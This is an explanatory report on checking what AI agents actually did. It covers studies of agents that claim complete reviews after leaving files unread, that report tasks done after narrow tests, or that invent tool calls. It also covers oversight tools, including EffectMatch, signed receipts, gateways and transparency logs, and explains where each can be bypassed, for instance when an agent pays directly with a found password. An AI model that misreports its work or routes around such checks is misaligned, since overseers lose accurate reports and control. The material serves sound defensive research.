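Asking another model to read the record of a run did little to expose false successes. Advani tried five models as judges, sometimes with the full task specification. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench. The three judges Advani analysed more closely tended to accept the claims of agents that sounded confident. Newer models might do better, but Advani recommends checking the system's state directly when the stakes are high.

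Newer agents also give misleading accounts of their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. All the tools worked, and the files fitted within every model's input limit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

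An agent may also base its claim on too narrow a check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to create the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) for new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for some existing tables, its program stopped before the step that ensured the indexes existed.

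### The tool's return value

A return value usually comes from closer to the backend than the agent's statement, but it can still be wrong. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, using the BreakingWeb benchmark. Agents attempted each of 519 tasks twice, once on an ordinary copy of a website and once on a copy with a deliberate complication. In some of the complicated versions, the agent received a forged HTTP 200 response, the usual code for success, while the data on the server stayed the same.

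Six agents that read web pages as text failed 70% of the 504 runs with forged responses. Some of these runs would have failed anyway, because the same agents completed only 33% to 72% of tasks on the ordinary sites. But the forged response clearly affected an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to return a purchase. It completed this task on the ordinary site, but in the forged run it submitted the return request, received the forged response and declared the task finished without checking the order.

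Across all the complications, 54% to 85% of the runs that these agents declared finished had failed, depending on the model. Yin and colleagues added the complications on purpose, so the percentages don't show how often real websites mislead agents. A competent user could detect and work around every complication. People's pass rate fell by 10 percentage points on their first attempt, compared with 18 to 28 points for the agents.

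A return value can be accurate even when the result is wrong, for example when an agent successfully updates the wrong customer's record. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks and checked the final data for wrong, missing and extra changes. In many failed runs, the agent made valid calls that changed the data, and the run ended normally.

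Claude Opus 5, which had the best results in that study, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. An agent that handled an invoice correctly yesterday may therefore get the same kind of task wrong today, so the sender needs evidence about each run.

### Readback of the requested record

A useful readback has to check the right details. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues define success by a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true of the data after the action. For an invoice task, their postcondition was

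*C*(*S*′) = the row exists, and its invoice number and amount match the request,

where *S*′ is the state after the action. A query that only checked whether the row existed would pass even if the amount was missing. Their check can return "true", "false" or "unknown", because a query soon after the action may read an old copy of the data.

Verifying that a record is correct can miss extra writes. Among runs in which agents retried without checking, 96% ended with correct invoice data, even though 76% had produced duplicates.

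Readback can also miss other unwanted changes. In 18% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for the six agents, every required change was in place, but the agent had usually also altered data it should have left alone. Someone who checked only the requested changes would have accepted these runs.

A query that returned "paid" for invoice 4711 would miss the notification the trigger wrote, because it is in another table. If a mailing program sends every new notification, Hartmann could receive a message that nobody in the accounts department had approved. The query also doesn't show who changed the status. A colleague might have marked the invoice as paid by hand after the agent's request failed.

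### Observing every relevant change

Comparing all the relevant data before and after the action can reveal the unapproved notification. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this in a benchmark built on copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Its program records the data at the start and end of each task and lists every addition, deletion and modification. The agent fails the task if there is any unexpected change outside explicitly ignored fields, such as the time of the last update.

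Even this comparison could miss the notification, because someone has to decide which effects count as relevant. Pysklo and colleagues treat internal side effects such as notifications as irrelevant because the agent can't observe them, so their copies of the services don't have to reproduce them. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an accounts department would want notifications included.

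A comparison after the action may also come too late to prevent harm. In a September 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues described EffectMatch, a program they built that, before a database makes changes permanent, can compare them with what was approved.

### The approved changes and the observed changes

EffectMatch compares two collections of changes. The *approved outcome*, *A*, contains the lasting changes that the approver accepts for one execution, and the approver fixes it before execution begins. For the invoice,

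*A* = {status of invoice 4711: *pending* → *paid*}.

The *execution outcome*, *E*, contains the changes that the execution actually made. If the trigger writes a notification,

*E* = {status of invoice 4711: *pending* → *paid*; new notification about 4711}.

Both collections count repeated changes, so two identical notifications would not match an approval for one. EffectMatch then reaches one of three verdicts.

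| Verdict | Condition | What it would mean for invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | *E* is complete and equals *A* | The status changed as approved, and no other observed data changed |
| Diverged | *E* is complete but does not equal *A* | The trigger also wrote a notification, or the status did not change as approved |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch cannot establish that *E* is complete | The trigger might have changed a table that EffectMatch could not observe |

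*E* is complete if it includes every change that the execution made within a declared boundary and attributes each one to that execution. The boundary specifies which data EffectMatch observes and the routes by which a change could reach that data. EffectMatch can therefore give an exact verdict only if it found no extra changes and could have observed any that occurred.

The verdict also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. One version counts only the operations on each table. If the agent updated invoice 4171 instead of 4711, this version would still find one update to the invoice table and report a match. A more detailed version compares individual records and their values, so it would catch the mistake.

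EffectMatch can compare either individual writes or the net difference between the starting and final data. If a program changed an invoice to *cancelled* and then back to *pending*, it would make two writes, but the net difference would be zero. Someone has to choose the method before the action runs.

The application or the person responsible for the task supplies *A*, and *E* comes from records that EffectMatch collects at the backend, so the agent supplies neither.

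In one experiment, a customer wanted to cancel whatever could still be cancelled in an order. The order contained a phone that had already been delivered and a phone case that had not been shipped. To construct *A*, the researchers wrote rules that cancelled the case, refunded its price of 35 by the original payment methods and marked the order as partially cancelled. All other business data had to stay the same. When they changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result even though it included the requested cancellation.

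### Holding a database transaction open

EffectMatch works best with a database that can hold changes in an unfinished transaction. With PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the process for invoice 4711 would be as follows.

1. The application approves *A* for one execution and ties the approval to the current data. If it has recorded Hartmann's blocklisting since then, EffectMatch refuses to proceed.
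2. EffectMatch checks the routes by which the command could cause a lasting change, such as triggers or a connection to another database. It must be able to observe or block each one. If it finds a route that it can't classify, it does not run the command.
3. It opens a transaction, locks the tables within the boundary and runs the command. The database reports success, but the changes are not yet permanent.
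4. It makes any postponed triggers run immediately. It then collects records of all the writes to those tables, including writes made by triggers.
5. It compares *E* with *A*. If they differ, or if *E* may be incomplete, it rolls back the transaction, which undoes the changes.
6. If they match, it checks the data and the database's configuration again. It then commits the same transaction that it inspected.
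7. It saves the decision in a journal. A program that does dependent work, such as reconciling the accounts, must read the journal first and may continue only if it finds a confirmed exact result.

In the example, step 5 reveals the unapproved notification, so EffectMatch rolls back both changes. The invoice stays pending and the notifications table stays empty. The sender avoids the unwanted notification but doesn't get the change they asked for. Someone then has to fix the trigger or approve a new *A* that includes the notification.

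The journal is needed because a later program might otherwise rely on the database's report of success in step 3. In one test, Zhang and colleagues removed the saved record of a mismatch, and a dependent action went ahead in all 20 runs. With the record in place, EffectMatch blocked the action every time.

The commit also needs to be tied to the inspected transaction. In another test, EffectMatch checked an invoice file with the status "paid", and the researchers then replaced it with one marked "cancelled". Without the checks that tied the permission to the inspected version, EffectMatch saved the replacement in all 20 runs.

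### Backends that cannot undo an effect

Many remote services cannot hold a change for inspection. Zhang and colleagues divide backends into three classes by how much EffectMatch can control.

| Class | What EffectMatch can do | Example | If the result does not match *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotable | Inspect a change before making it permanent | A database transaction | It discards the change |
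| Mediated | Build the request from *A* and send it through a route that it alone controls | A payment service that accepts idempotency keys and gives its credentials only to EffectMatch | The effect remains, but dependent work stops |
| Opaque | Restrict the requests that pass through it and examine whatever evidence is available afterwards | An outside service that the agent can also reach by another route | The effect remains, but dependent work stops |

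With a mediated backend, EffectMatch prevents some mistakes by building the request itself, so an agent can't add an unapproved field. But the service could still have an effect that nobody requested, and EffectMatch would find it only afterward.

To test an opaque backend, the researchers simulated a remote service that made an extra change. In all 20 runs, EffectMatch detected the change and stopped the next action, but the extra change remained. When EffectMatch could not read back the result, it recorded the outcome as uncertain and again stopped the next action.

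If the payment service sent Hartmann the wrong amount, EffectMatch could stop the accounts system from marking the invoice as paid, but it could not take the money back. Requesting a refund would be a new action requiring its own approval.

A test on GitHub, a service for storing and managing code, shows how limited remote evidence can be. The researchers changed issues, which are records of bugs or planned work, and then read back five fields, including the title and labels. The fields matched in all 40 ordinary runs. EffectMatch blocked later work in all 40 runs where the title had been changed separately and in all 40 where the fields could not be read back. But the check could not establish whether the agent's request had caused a mismatch, and it would have missed changes outside the five fields.

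### Tests with injected faults

The main experiments compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with a simpler check. All the faults were injected on purpose. The table counts only the faulty runs that produced a wrong result.

| Test | Source of *A* | Wrong results | Committed by direct execution | Committed with the simpler check | Committed by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | Calculated from the request and starting data | 27 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
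| 12 business tasks | Calculated from the request and starting data | 117 | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks | Saved from an earlier clean run | 492 | 492 | 276 | 0 |

In the database tests, hidden triggers added a write, removed a required row or altered a value, while the submitted commands stayed the same. The simpler check was a rule, written with the AgentSpec tool, that limited which tables a command could change. When an unapproved write was visible in the command, the rule rejected it in all nine runs. It accepted all 27 hidden faults because it had no evidence of what the triggers had done. Direct execution already used transactions, so transactions did not help without a comparison against *A*.

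The 12 business tasks involved shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers omitted a call, repeated a call, altered a value or changed an unrelated field. The simpler check, which discarded the results if a tool reported an error, missed all 117 wrong results. In another 27 runs, the repeated call did not change the final data. EffectMatch accepted all 27, while the simpler check unnecessarily blocked 12.

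In the 206-task test, EffectMatch kept the correct result in all 618 runs without injected faults. The simpler check kept it in 597, because it rejected some runs in which a tool failed but the agent's recorded calls then corrected the problem. EffectMatch also rejected all the wrong results. But the researchers had obtained each *A* by running the correct calls once and saving the result. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch can compare a result with a supplied answer, but not whether an application could have worked out that answer in advance.

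The perfect scores in all three tests don't mean that EffectMatch would catch every mistake in practice. The researchers supplied *A* and injected faults into data that EffectMatch could observe, so any program that correctly compared *A* with that data should have caught them all. In a separate test, they left an extra write out of *E*, and EffectMatch committed the wrong result in all 20 runs.

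Another experiment shows why no approver could have caught the hidden effects in advance. The researchers prepared 38 pairs of cases, each with one harmful case that would have a hidden effect and one clean case that would not. The information available before execution was identical within each pair. An approver that allowed *x* clean cases therefore also allowed the *x* matching harmful ones and could stop at most 38 − *x*. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, allowed eight clean cases and stopped 30 harmful ones. Observing the results after execution made it possible to accept all 38 clean cases and reject all 38 harmful ones.

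The researchers also ran live agents on six tasks, with 108 runs in total. Every agent reached the correct result, so this experiment did not test whether EffectMatch catches agents' own mistakes. It did reveal a problem with how EffectMatch was connected to the agents. In three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, the agent did not call the tool that ended the task, so the correct result was never saved. The researchers then changed the surrounding software to end the task automatically, and repeats of those three runs succeeded.

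### Recovery and runtime cost

A crash can separate the change from the record of the decision. To test this, Zhang and colleagues stopped EffectMatch at different points in 18 tasks, running each task five times per stopping point. Two new processes then checked whether dependent work could continue.

| When EffectMatch stopped | Runs with the correct result saved | Runs in which dependent work could continue |
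|---|---|---|
| Before it saved the result | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| After it saved the result but before it wrote the journal entry | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| After it wrote the journal entry | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |

The middle row shows the drawback of relying on the journal. The data was correct, but dependent work could not continue until someone compared the data with the approval and settled the outcome. The new processes in the experiment could not do this. For invoice 4711, the database could already contain the right status while reconciliation waited. This is safer than continuing after an unknown result, but a company would need a procedure for clearing such cases.

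In a timing test on the same 18 tasks, EffectMatch typically took about 4.35 times as long as direct execution, but the median increase was only 1.08 milliseconds. In PostgreSQL, checking the possible routes to lasting changes raised the median time for one operation from 13.3 to 29.1 milliseconds. Both delays are small compared with the seconds an agent may spend reasoning.

The figures exclude model calls and delays from remote services. They also come from alternating individual runs, so they don't measure how long other users would wait for the tables that EffectMatch locks. Those waits could matter in a busy accounts system, especially if the locks cover tables that the action was never meant to change.

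### Specifying the approval and the boundary

Someone has to write the rules that produce *A*. For the 12 business tasks, the researchers chose requests that left no choices open and wrote the specifications by hand. For the database tests, they implemented only three of the source benchmark's 21 tasks. Some of the others would have required EffectMatch to check new functions, triggers or permission rules instead of ordinary data.

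Even a detailed request can be ambiguous. One database task required the agent to add two employees and delete one, which would leave nine, but the last sentence of the instructions gave the total as ten. The researchers followed the detailed instructions and put nine in *A*. If the requester had wanted ten, EffectMatch would have rejected the result they wanted.

A mistyped invoice number would cause the opposite error. If the person in accounts meant 4171 but typed 4711, EffectMatch would still return "exact" for the change to invoice 4711, unless that person noticed the mistake in *A* before execution.

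Specifying *A* is easier to justify for routine actions, because a company can reuse the rules. The researchers' cancellation rule takes the order and its starting data as inputs, so it can produce a different *A* for each order. A rule for marking invoices as paid could work the same way.

Someone also has to set the boundary and keep it up to date. In the database tests, it covered 11 to 13 tables per task, including tables that the request did not mention. For invoice 4711, it would need to include the notifications table and the trigger that writes to it. EffectMatch won't run a command if it finds a route it can't classify, which protects against some omissions. But its checks cover only the kinds of route its developers anticipated, and administrators must keep parts of the configuration unchanged while an action runs. The boundary also can't extend beyond the systems that EffectMatch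 can observe. If the accounts department approved the notification and a separate mailing program later sent it to the wrong address, EffectMatch would still report the database change as "exact".

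## What a signed receipt proves, depending on who signs it

EffectMatch compares an approval with the data at the time of the action. An auditor who reviews that action six months later has to rely on records, which someone may have edited since. A *receipt* is a signed record of a decision or action, and its signature makes such edits detectable.

Suppose the accounts agent pays Hartmann €1,200. The software that runs the agent, the gateway that checks the request and the payment service that carries it out could each sign a receipt. The signatures might be equally hard to forge, but each signer observed a different part of the transaction. Most designs for such receipts come from 2026 preprints and drafts by single authors, several of whom also develop the software they describe.

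### What a signature establishes

Most of these designs use a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the receipt's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, someone who held the private key signed exactly those bytes. Changing €1,200 to €1,300 after signing would make the check fail.

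The person checking a receipt also needs to know whose key was used to sign it. A forger could write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would pass. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) therefore requires people to get the public key from an authenticated source outside the receipt. Farley describes a signature that verifies under an attacker's key as "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. Farley added the requirement after a public test exposed its absence from an earlier version of the proposal.

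A valid signature doesn't make a statement true. If a bug caused the payment service to record every payment as successful, its false receipts would still pass the signature check. The signature also can't show that the signer wrote a receipt for every action. The time in a receipt is likewise only the signer's claim.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested whether an intact record shows that a claim is supported. Their receipts use hashes to link a statement in an agent's answer to a passage in a source document and to the steps the agent took. They started with 16 valid receipts and altered each in nine ways, for example by changing a hash or the order of events. Their checker rejected all 144 altered receipts. But when they left the links intact and worded unsupported claims to get past a simple text comparison, it accepted all 16.

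That comparison accepted a claim if at least half of its words appeared in the source, so "Hartmann was not paid" would pass if the source contained "Hartmann was paid". A stricter comparison, which looked for conflicts between claim and source, still accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims in a set of 384 independently judged pairs.

Someone can also present a genuine receipt as evidence for the wrong action. When Hu and colleagues moved claims from one execution to another, a citation and a separate log of the agent's steps exposed only 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, and hashing the claim, its source and the steps together raised it to 99%. A receipt for the Hartmann payment should therefore include the idempotency key or a hash of the exact request. With only the supplier's name and the date, it could pass as evidence for a different payment to the same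 supplier that day.

### Receipts from the agent's runtime

The *runtime* is the software that runs an agent. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime makes it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses this separation to detect invented or misreported tool results. For the Hartmann payment, the method would work as follows.

1. The model asks the runtime to pay Hartmann €1,200.
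2. The runtime calls the payment tool. It then writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, the time, and selected facts such as the amount. It signs the receipt with a key that the model does not have.
3. The runtime gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim, for example as direct tool output or as an inference. It also cites the receipt that supports the claim.
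5. A program compares the claims with the receipts before the user gets the answer.

If the model's output lists a payment to Hartmann but the runtime never called the tool, the program finds no receipt. If the output lists a payment of €12,000, the amount does not match the receipt.

Basu tested the method on 1,800 invented agent answers in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained a deliberate error and 600 were correct.

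| Error in the agent's answer | Share detected |
|---|---|
| It referred to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| It claimed that a search found nothing, although there were results | 91.3% |
| It gave a wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| It gave the wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| It presented an inference as a fact from the tool | 82.3% |
| It cited a web page that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

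Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of correct answers. But the test contained 200 examples of each type of error, so the rates in the table imply an overall rate of about 87%. Both figures are well above the 68% detected by the best alternative, a classifier that looked for signs of error in the answer's text. The receipt check added about 12 milliseconds per answer.

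Basu tested the method on errors that were easy for it to detect. To simulate an invented tool call, for example, Basu inserted an identifier that matched no call. Real agents may describe invented calls more vaguely, and a program has to recognise such a claim before it can look for the receipt.

Basu's signatures also differ from the kind described above because they use HMAC, in which the same secret key creates and checks a signature. An auditor who had the key to check receipts could also forge them, and so could the company that runs the agent. The receipts can therefore protect the accounts department from a model that misreports its work, but Hartmann would have little reason to accept them in a dispute with the company.

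Basu describes the signature inconsistently. The text includes the number of results among the protected fields, but the printed formula omits both that number and the selected facts. If the software followed the formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the payment amount in the list of facts without invalidating the signature. Anyone who had kept the tool's original output could still use its hash to detect the change.

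A runtime's receipt is also only as accurate as the tool's reply. In the BreakingWeb tests, agents received forged success codes while the data on the server stayed the same. A runtime would have signed an accurate record of that false reply. Basu acknowledges this limit and reports that 98.7% of claims were correct in answers the program rated "Fully Verified", with most of the remaining errors coming from tools that had returned wrong data.

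### Receipts from the gateway

A gateway runs outside the agent, so it can record the payment request without relying on the model's account. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes requirements for systems that intercept agents' actions. Every action needs a signed receipt that people can check offline. For the Hartmann payment, it would contain:

- the tool, the operation, the parameters and the time, including the payee and the amount;
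- the session, with what the agent had done in it so far;
- the person, service account and agent behind the request, with their permissions;
- the decision, the policy that applied and the reason, as well as the name of any human approver;
- the outcome, including the details of any error.

The outcome field makes the receipt more than a record of a decision, but how much it proves depends on what the gateway could observe. Errico distinguishes an action's *output* (the value the tool returns) from its effect on other systems. A gateway receives the output, so if the payment service replied "success" and then failed to send the money, the gateway would still sign a receipt with a successful outcome.

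The requirements assume that the gateway, its keys, its policies and the computers it runs on are trustworthy. Errico treats tools as only partly trusted, because a gateway can restrict calls to a tool but can't prevent faults inside it. A gateway has no record of actions that bypass it, such as direct web requests, database connections or commands the agent runs on its own machine.

AARM is a specification, and Errico leaves measuring its speed to future work. For busy systems, Errico suggests that the gateway could enforce its decision immediately and create the receipt later. If the gateway crashed in between, a payment could go through without a receipt.

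Farley's format records much less about each action. A basic receipt has the tool's name, the decision, the time and the signer's identity, and it can include a hash of the policy. To protect privacy, Farley forbids gateways from including the tool's arguments. The receipt for the Hartmann payment would therefore show that the gateway allowed a call to the payment tool, but not the payee or amount the agent requested. A separate type of receipt for spending includes the amount and currency but has no field for the payee.

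An optional hash of the tool's input can fill this gap for anyone who has the original request. Farley intends another optional field, *action_ref*, to let two systems show that they evaluated the same action, but its formula uses only the agent's identity, the type of action, the required permissions and the time. Payments of €1,200 and €12,000 would have the same *action_ref* if those four values matched.

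Farley states that an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance". A reviewer could wrongly conclude that the payment happened because the gateway allowed it, or that it did not happen because there is no execution receipt. Evidence of execution belongs in a second receipt, issued after the tool returns. A second receipt signed by the gateway would still depend on the tool's reply.

A gateway can also include the reasons for its decision in the receipt, such as a statement that the finance department had approved Hartmann as a supplier. Because the gateway's operator controls everything in the receipt, this statement alone does not prove that the department gave its approval. Farley allows a reader to treat the statement as independent evidence only if it has its own valid signature, the reader got the signer's public key separately, and the gateway's operator does not control that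 key.

None of these formats is an established standard. Farley's is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the organisation that sets internet standards. Its latest version is from August 2026 and expires in March 2027. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026), another draft from August 2026, links receipt fields to legal requirements, including two articles of the EU AI Act. But the receipts it covers are evidence of access-control decisions, so a company could follow it closely and still lack evidence that Hartmann got the money.

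A third draft, Michalak's (2026) *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, places a gateway in a separate process from the agent, so that the agent has less opportunity to influence decisions about its own actions. Although the framework calls its receipt an "Agent Execution Receipt", Michalak describes these receipts as products of the gateway's enforcement decision. The draft's last version dates from April 2026 and has already expired.

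*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys Farley's and Michalak's drafts along with several products. Pipelock signs receipts in a separate process beside the agent, and lists signing by an independent third party as a future feature. Attested Intelligence sells a gateway that signs a receipt for every MCP tool call and links each receipt to the one before. In both cases, the company that runs the agent also controls the signer. Figuera developed a rival design, so the survey is not neutral, but control of the signer would matter if the company and Hartmann disagreed about whether the Hartmann payment went out, because the receipt would come from the company's own gateway.

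### Receipts from the service that carries out the action

Sello, a protocol published in May 2026 by Figuera, an independent researcher, would have the receiving service sign the receipt. For the Hartmann payment, the signer would be the payment service, which can observe better than the gateway whether it made the payment.

1. The accounts department creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the department can read.
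2. The public key goes into the agent's *authorization token*, a signed credential that the agent presents to services. If someone replaced the key with another, the token's signature would no longer be valid.
3. The agent sends the token with its payment request. The payment service checks the token's signature and takes the department's public key from it.
4. The service makes the payment or refuses to.
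5. It writes a receipt that contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
6. It encrypts the receipt with the department's public key and signs the result with its own private key. An unencrypted header contains a hash of the token, an identifier for the service's signing key and the address of a public log.
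7. It sends the signed receipt to that log, which returns proof that the receipt is now part of it.
8. Later, the department calculates the hash of the token and searches the log for matching receipts. It finds the service's public key in a separate registry, checks the log's proof and the signature, and decrypts the receipt.

Neither the agent nor the company hosting it has the payment service's private key, so neither can forge the receipt. The encryption lets the service publish the receipt without revealing the payment, though outsiders can still tell which service signed it and how many receipts belong to the same token.

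The receipt could also resolve some of the timeouts described earlier. If the service made the payment but its reply was lost, the accounts department could find a "success" receipt in the log and know not to pay again. But a missing receipt wouldn't show that the payment hadn't been made, because the service might not have written the receipt yet.

The receipt contains only hashes of the input and output, so the department cannot read the payee or the amount from it. To check them, it needs a copy of the exact request, which it can hash and compare with the receipt. The agent can safely supply the copy, because a false one would almost certainly produce a different hash. If nobody kept a copy, the department could confirm that the request was not the one it expected, but might not be able to find out what the agent had requested instead.

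Sello also limits the damage from a stolen signing key. Suppose a thief steals the payment service's key on Monday, the service revokes it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the thief signs a false receipt dated the previous Friday. The department would reject it, because Sello compares the revocation time with the time the log added the receipt, which the thief can't choose. A false receipt logged before Tuesday's revocation would still pass.

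### What Sello costs and where it fails

On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took a median of 0.28 milliseconds. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes. When Figuera checked receipts in batches, the rate was about 100,000 every 32 seconds.

These figures cover little more than the cryptography, because the log was simulated inside the same program, with no network delays. To keep network delays from slowing payments, Figuera suggests that a service reply to the agent first and send the receipt to the log in the background. As with Errico's suggestion for gateways, a crash at the wrong moment could leave a payment without a receipt. Figuera did not test whether people could use the receipts to detect a misbehaving agent.

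Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipts under the protocol when it acts without calling a participating service, so its owner can't tell whether it acted or did nothing. Figuera suggests a remedy in which certain services would send regular signals during a session, so that a gap would be suspicious. However, the company that runs the agent could block those signals too.

A service could also cooperate with that company and sign a false receipt. As a defence, Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services that took part in the same action. This would help with a travel booking that involved an airline, a hotel and a bank, but less with the Hartmann payment, where the payment service might be the only service the agent called.

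Sello's protection against repeated receipts could hide a real duplicate payment. A service might sign two receipts for a single event, so Sello treats receipts as one event if they have the same signing key, token, action type, input hash and output hash, and times within the same second. If the network delivered the Hartmann request twice within a second and the service paid both times, these values could all match. The accounts department would then count only one payment. A unique transaction number in each reply would prevent this by making the output hashes differ.

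The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. By Figuera's own account, no service had adopted Sello in 2026. Figuera suggests that laws might require such receipts, that customers might pay more for services that provide them, or that payment systems might settle only transactions with a receipt. Until one of these happens, the accounts department would probably have to negotiate for receipts in its contract with the payment service.

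### Public logs and outside witnesses

The log in Sello is a *transparency log*, a public record to which people can add entries but from which they cannot secretly remove any. It combines the hashes of all its entries in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, called the *root*. For four receipts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a hash function *H*, a simplified version of the calculation is

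root = *H*(*H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)), *H*(*H*(*c*), *H*(*d*))).

Suppose *c* is the receipt for the Hartmann payment. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies *H*(*d*) and *H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)). The accounts department calculates *H*(*c*) itself, combines the three values and compares the result with the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so about 20 hashes are enough for a log with a million entries.

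If the operator altered or deleted *c*, the root would change, but the operator could calculate a new root for the altered log and present it as the original. It could also show the accounts department a log that included the payment while showing Hartmann one that did not. Outside *witnesses* make both deceptions much harder. These independent organisations sign each new root after checking that entries have only been added since the previous root. If everyone insists on a root with enough witness signatures, the operator would need the witnesses' help to rewrite the log or keep two versions of it.

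A company could also submit receipts from its own gateway to a public log. Farley describes an optional way to do this with Rekor, a log that software developers already use. The log's timestamp would show that a receipt existed by a certain date, so the company could not backdate a receipt it created after a dispute began. The decision in the receipt could still be wrong, because the log does not check whether the statements it stores are true.

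A log also doesn't show that a set of receipts is complete. Farley's format can link receipts in a chain by putting a hash of each receipt in the next one. Suppose a gateway issues 40 receipts and the last is for the Hartmann payment. If someone deletes receipt 20, the hash in receipt 21 no longer matches the receipt before it. But if someone deletes receipt 40, the other 39 still form a valid chain. To detect this, an auditor needs a signed statement that gives the number of receipts and the hash of the last one, kept somewhere the company can't change it, such as a public log.

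Searches in Sello have a similar problem. If a log held 20 receipts for the agent's token and returned only ten, those ten would pass every check. The operator might have withheld the others, the search index might be incomplete, or the accounts department might have searched the wrong log. Rekor, which Sello uses as its reference log, may need extra software to support searches by token.

Figuera suggests three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its search results are complete, the accounts department could download the whole log and search it independently, or services could send each receipt to several logs. These help find receipts that reached a log, but not ones that the payment service never submitted.

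### What a receiver's "success" can leave out

Even an honest payment service may sign a receipt before the money is sent. Sello has no status for a pending payment, and Figuera does not define what a service must have done before it can use "success". One service might sign when it accepts the payment instruction, and another only after the bank has sent the money. If the bank later rejected the instruction, the first service's receipt would still contain "success", and Sello does not require the service to publish a correction.

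The service that receives the call may also be an intermediary. Figuera allows MCP servers and other tool endpoints to sign receipts, and these often pass the work on to another system. When the agent marks invoice 4711 as paid, the tool server could sign a "success" receipt based on the database's reply. It might have no evidence of the notification that the trigger wrote, and the output hash would cover only the reply. If the accounts department runs the tool server, the server's receipt isn't independent either.

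A receipt is therefore most useful when the signer controls the system where the action takes effect and states exactly what it checked. For the Hartmann payment, "the bank sent €1,200 to this account at 14:05" would be much better evidence than "success". The table compares what each signer could establish about the payment.

| Signer | What it observed | What its signature can prove | What the reader must trust |
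|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's runtime | The tool call it made and the reply it received | The runtime recorded this call and reply, so the model's account can be checked against them | The runtime, the company that runs it and the accuracy of the tool's reply |
| Gateway, before the payment | The request and the policy that applied | The gateway allowed the request | The gateway and the company that runs it |
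| Gateway, after the reply | The request it forwarded and the reply it received | The gateway recorded a reply that reported success | The gateway, the company that runs it and the accuracy of the payment service's reply |
| Payment service | The request it received and its own handling of it | The service stated that the payment succeeded | The service's honesty and records, its definition of "success" and the registry of public keys |
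| Public log, with witnesses | The encrypted receipt and the growth of the log | The receipt was in the log by a certain time and nobody has changed it since | The log's clock and enough of the witnesses |

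## When an intermediary can vouch for execution

A gateway's receipt for the Hartmann payment is weak evidence if the agent has another way to pay Hartmann, or if the gateway merely repeats the payment service's reply. A company can fix both problems by giving the gateway the only credentials the payment service accepts, having it send exactly the approved request, and having it look up the finished payment. The gateway would then have nearly as much evidence as the sender could obtain, so its report would deserve considerable weight.

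This depends on four conditions. The table shows what could happen to the €1,200 payment if one of them failed while the others held.

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The gateway holds the only credentials | The agent finds a password in a configuration file and pays Hartmann directly. The gateway's records are accurate, but the payment isn't in them |
| The gateway sends the exact approved request | A program changes the amount after approval, and the gateway sends €12,000 |
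| The gateway records each attempt before sending it | The gateway crashes just after the payment, restarts with no trace of it and pays again |
| The gateway observes the result where the effect occurs | The service replies "success", the bank later rejects the payment, and the gateway reports a payment that Hartmann never received |

Binding an approval to the exact request satisfies the second condition, and a competent programmer can build the third into the gateway. The fourth depends on what the payment service lets outsiders look up. The first condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns everything outside the gateway.

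### Closing the other routes

*Complete mediation*, a principle dating from 1975, means that no effect can occur except through the checking component. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a preprint on enforcing agents' commitments, points out that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, so the company also has to isolate the agent. In its example, an agent deletes messages from a mailbox while an approved tool is reading it, so the tool's result depends on what the agent does, even if someone has checked the tool.

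An exact definition comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, a preprint about a system called SpecHarness. For an action *a*, they consider every available path π that could produce an equivalent effect. The action is *closed* if

for every such π, either π goes through the check for *a* or the system blocks π.

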